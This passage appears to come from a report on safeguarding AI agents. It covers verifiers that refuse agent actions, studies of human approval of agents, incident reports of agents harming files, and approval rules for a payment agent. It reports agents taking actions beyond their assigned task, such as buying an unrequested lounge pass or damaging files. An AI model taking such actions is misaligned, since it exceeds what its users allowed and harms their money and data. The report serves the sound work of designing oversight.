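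The study shows that these models rarely found a permitted way to finish after a refusal. Of the runs in which the verifier rejected something, 18.7 per cent ended in success, safe or unsafe, compared with 21.3 per cent of runs with no rejection or technical error. Success fell to 7.7 per cent in runs with both a rejection and a technical error. Larger models may recover better. Dantas and colleagues give the study's finding their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it.

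Sah and colleagues propose letting an agent use an identifier only if an earlier tool result contains it. This rule would have stopped the John Doe request, but a practical version would also have to accept details that the customer supplies. The payment guard could apply the same idea by accepting only account numbers from the supplier register. An operator should count completed tasks as well as blocked ones at every stage of the release, because staff are likely to work around a guard that refuses too much.

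### When human approval helps

A person can catch mistakes that no formula covers, such as an invoice for chairs that nobody ordered, but people also miss many. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these and let through 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required.

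A second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. This group received fewer requests, 10.9 on average, but blocked only about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

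In a third group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven unwanted ones. These people blocked 53.9 per cent, so reducing the number of requests did not by itself make them more careful. However, the session involved no real money and took about 11 minutes, which is too short to measure the effect of months of routine approvals.

Evidence on longer use comes from interviews and incident reports. Software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example,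 a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

Frequent requests therefore weaken approval, because people start approving out of habit or turn it off. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the usual alternative in commercial agents is an automatic reviewer that users have little or no control over. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes screening by risk, where people see only the doubtful cases, as more promising, but found no commercial product that used it.

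Approving the payment agent's 1,000 payments a month would take 33 hours at two minutes each. If the approver caught 60 per cent of harmful payments, the earlier upper limit of 11 harmful payments a month would fall to about 4. The company could instead require approval only for new suppliers and for amounts above 200 euros. If 50 payments a month met those conditions, approving them would take less than two hours. Several smaller harmful payments could still get through, but the prepaid account would limit their total.

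Those 50 requests should show the approver information that the guard doesn't have. A message that reads "Pay 400 euros to the paper merchant?" only repeats the guard's data. If it also shows the purchase order, the delivery note and the last payment to the same merchant, she can recognise a reminder for an invoice the company has already paid. The request should also state whether anyone can reverse the payment, and until when.
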